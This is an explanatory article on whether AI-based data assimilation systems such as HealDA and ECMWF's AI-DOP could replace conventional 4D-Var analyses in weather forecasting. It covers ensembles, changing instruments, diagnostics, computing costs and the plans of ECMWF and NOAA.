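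Some of the variation among the ensemble's starting states comes from *singular vectors*, the patterns of error that grow fastest over the first days of a forecast. ECMWF combines them at random and scales them to give the ensemble a realistic spread. HealDA's single analysis can't replace this set of states, but Huracan, another AI system, can produce such a set.

Even a change to a conventional analysis can cause errors in an AI forecast. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes a case in which ECMWF's AIFS produced unphysical rainfall after an IFS upgrade changed the soil moisture in its starting state. A physics-based model calculates the effects of wetter or drier soil from equations, but a neural network can fail when its input no longer resembles its training data. Replacing 4D-Var with an AI analysis would change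 the input much more than an upgrade does. HealDA also doesn't estimate soil moisture, so AIFS would need another source for it.

Changes to the instruments cause similar difficulties. Huang and colleagues consider neural networks that take observations directly as input impractical, because developers must retrain them whenever the layout of stations and satellites changes. HealDA weakens this objection because it coped with missing sounders without retraining. Gupta and colleagues also expect it to accept new instruments similar to those it already uses, perhaps with some extra training. A new type of sensor would need a small additional network and examples to train it on.

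Conventional systems don't adapt to new sensors automatically either. Gupta and colleagues point out that each new sensor requires new error estimates, bias corrections and quality checks, followed by slow tuning. But this work doesn't require years of past readings from the sensor.

Weather services also need to find the cause when a forecast or an instrument fails. ECMWF compares each reading with the background before using it. Dahoui and colleagues explain that this check is independent because the background contains only earlier observations. Statistics from these comparisons show whether an instrument is drifting. Other weather centres publish similar statistics, so ECMWF can tell a fault in its own processing from a fault in the instrument. A system without a background has no such check built in. But a HealDA operator could run a short AI forecast from each analysis and compare the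 next observations with it, without giving that forecast to the network. AI-DOP already uses an earlier forecast in this way.

Tracing a bad forecast back to its causes is only a partial obstacle for AI. Conventional centres use the adjoint model to calculate how sensitive a forecast's error is to each observation. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues applied the same kind of diagnostic to GraphDOP, including estimates of each observation's effect on forecast error, in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025). The diagnostic can identify an influential reading, but it doesn't explain why the network weighted it so heavily. In 4D-Var, a developer can look up the error variance and bias correction that determined the reading's weight.

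### Running cost is a reason to switch

Data assimilation accounts for a growing share of computing as AI reduces the amount needed for forecasts. In ECMWF's 2018 figures, it used 5,000 of 13,197 node-hours a day. If AI reduced the other 8,197 a thousandfold, data assimilation would account for more than 99% of the new total. Huang and colleagues likewise say that it accounts for most of the computing in AI forecasting.

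Reanalysis also takes a lot of computing time. ERA5's system produces only six to nine days of data per day of computing, according to Huang and colleagues. At that rate, a single continuous run over 42 years would take roughly five to seven years. AIFS-DOP covered 42 years in one working day, though on a much coarser grid. Training an analysis network also takes little computing.

A weather service would save this money only if it could switch off the conventional system. ECMWF's analysis provides the starting state for both the IFS and AIFS, as well as information that member states use for their own forecasting services. A 100 km analysis like HealDA's can't meet all these needs. As long as 4D-Var keeps running for other purposes, adding an AI analysis slightly increases the total cost.

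Switching off conventional data assimilation would also end the supply of new training data for most AI models. Beucler and colleagues warn that the training data, starting states and benchmarks that AI forecasting relies on would deteriorate if physics-based modelling did. AI-DOP would be least affected because it learns from observations.

### What weather services use and plan

ECMWF said on 3 November 2026 that it estimates the state of the atmosphere with 4D-Var, and described AI-DOP as a prototype. In April, Boucher and colleagues wrote that AIFS, ECMWF's operational AI model, has a "hard dependency on 4D-Var" and also depends on ECMWF's separate assimilation systems for the ocean and the land.

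NOAA also relies on conventional analyses. In August 2026, Smith and colleagues wrote that the GFS starts every six hours from the agency's Global Data Assimilation System, and the HRRR starts every hour from another conventional analysis. They call the reliance of Nested-EAGLE and most other AI models on such analyses "a fundamental limitation". NOAA scientists helped develop HealDA, but neither their paper nor Nvidia's announcement gives a date for operational use at the agency.

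Boucher and colleagues describe ECMWF's ambition for a purely AI-based system that goes from observations to forecasts, with AI-DOP as one candidate. They show it as a second stream beside the existing one, and Lean lists it as longer-term research. However, ECMWF says in *Newsletter No. 187* (spring 2026) that the objective is "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine the strengths of both approaches. For reanalysis, ECMWF expects ERA5 and ERA6 to remain the main source of training data, with observation-driven AI as a complement.

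Parts of the conventional system may therefore change before the whole does. Modigliani and colleagues suggest using AI to detect suspect observations, learn complicated observation operators and speed up the processing of raw measurements. These uses could improve 4D-Var without replacing it. Boucher and colleagues plan to give AI-DOP a longer history of observations by cycling a background. They also plan to train it with the CRPS, which would allow an ensemble, and to find ways to handle instruments that change.
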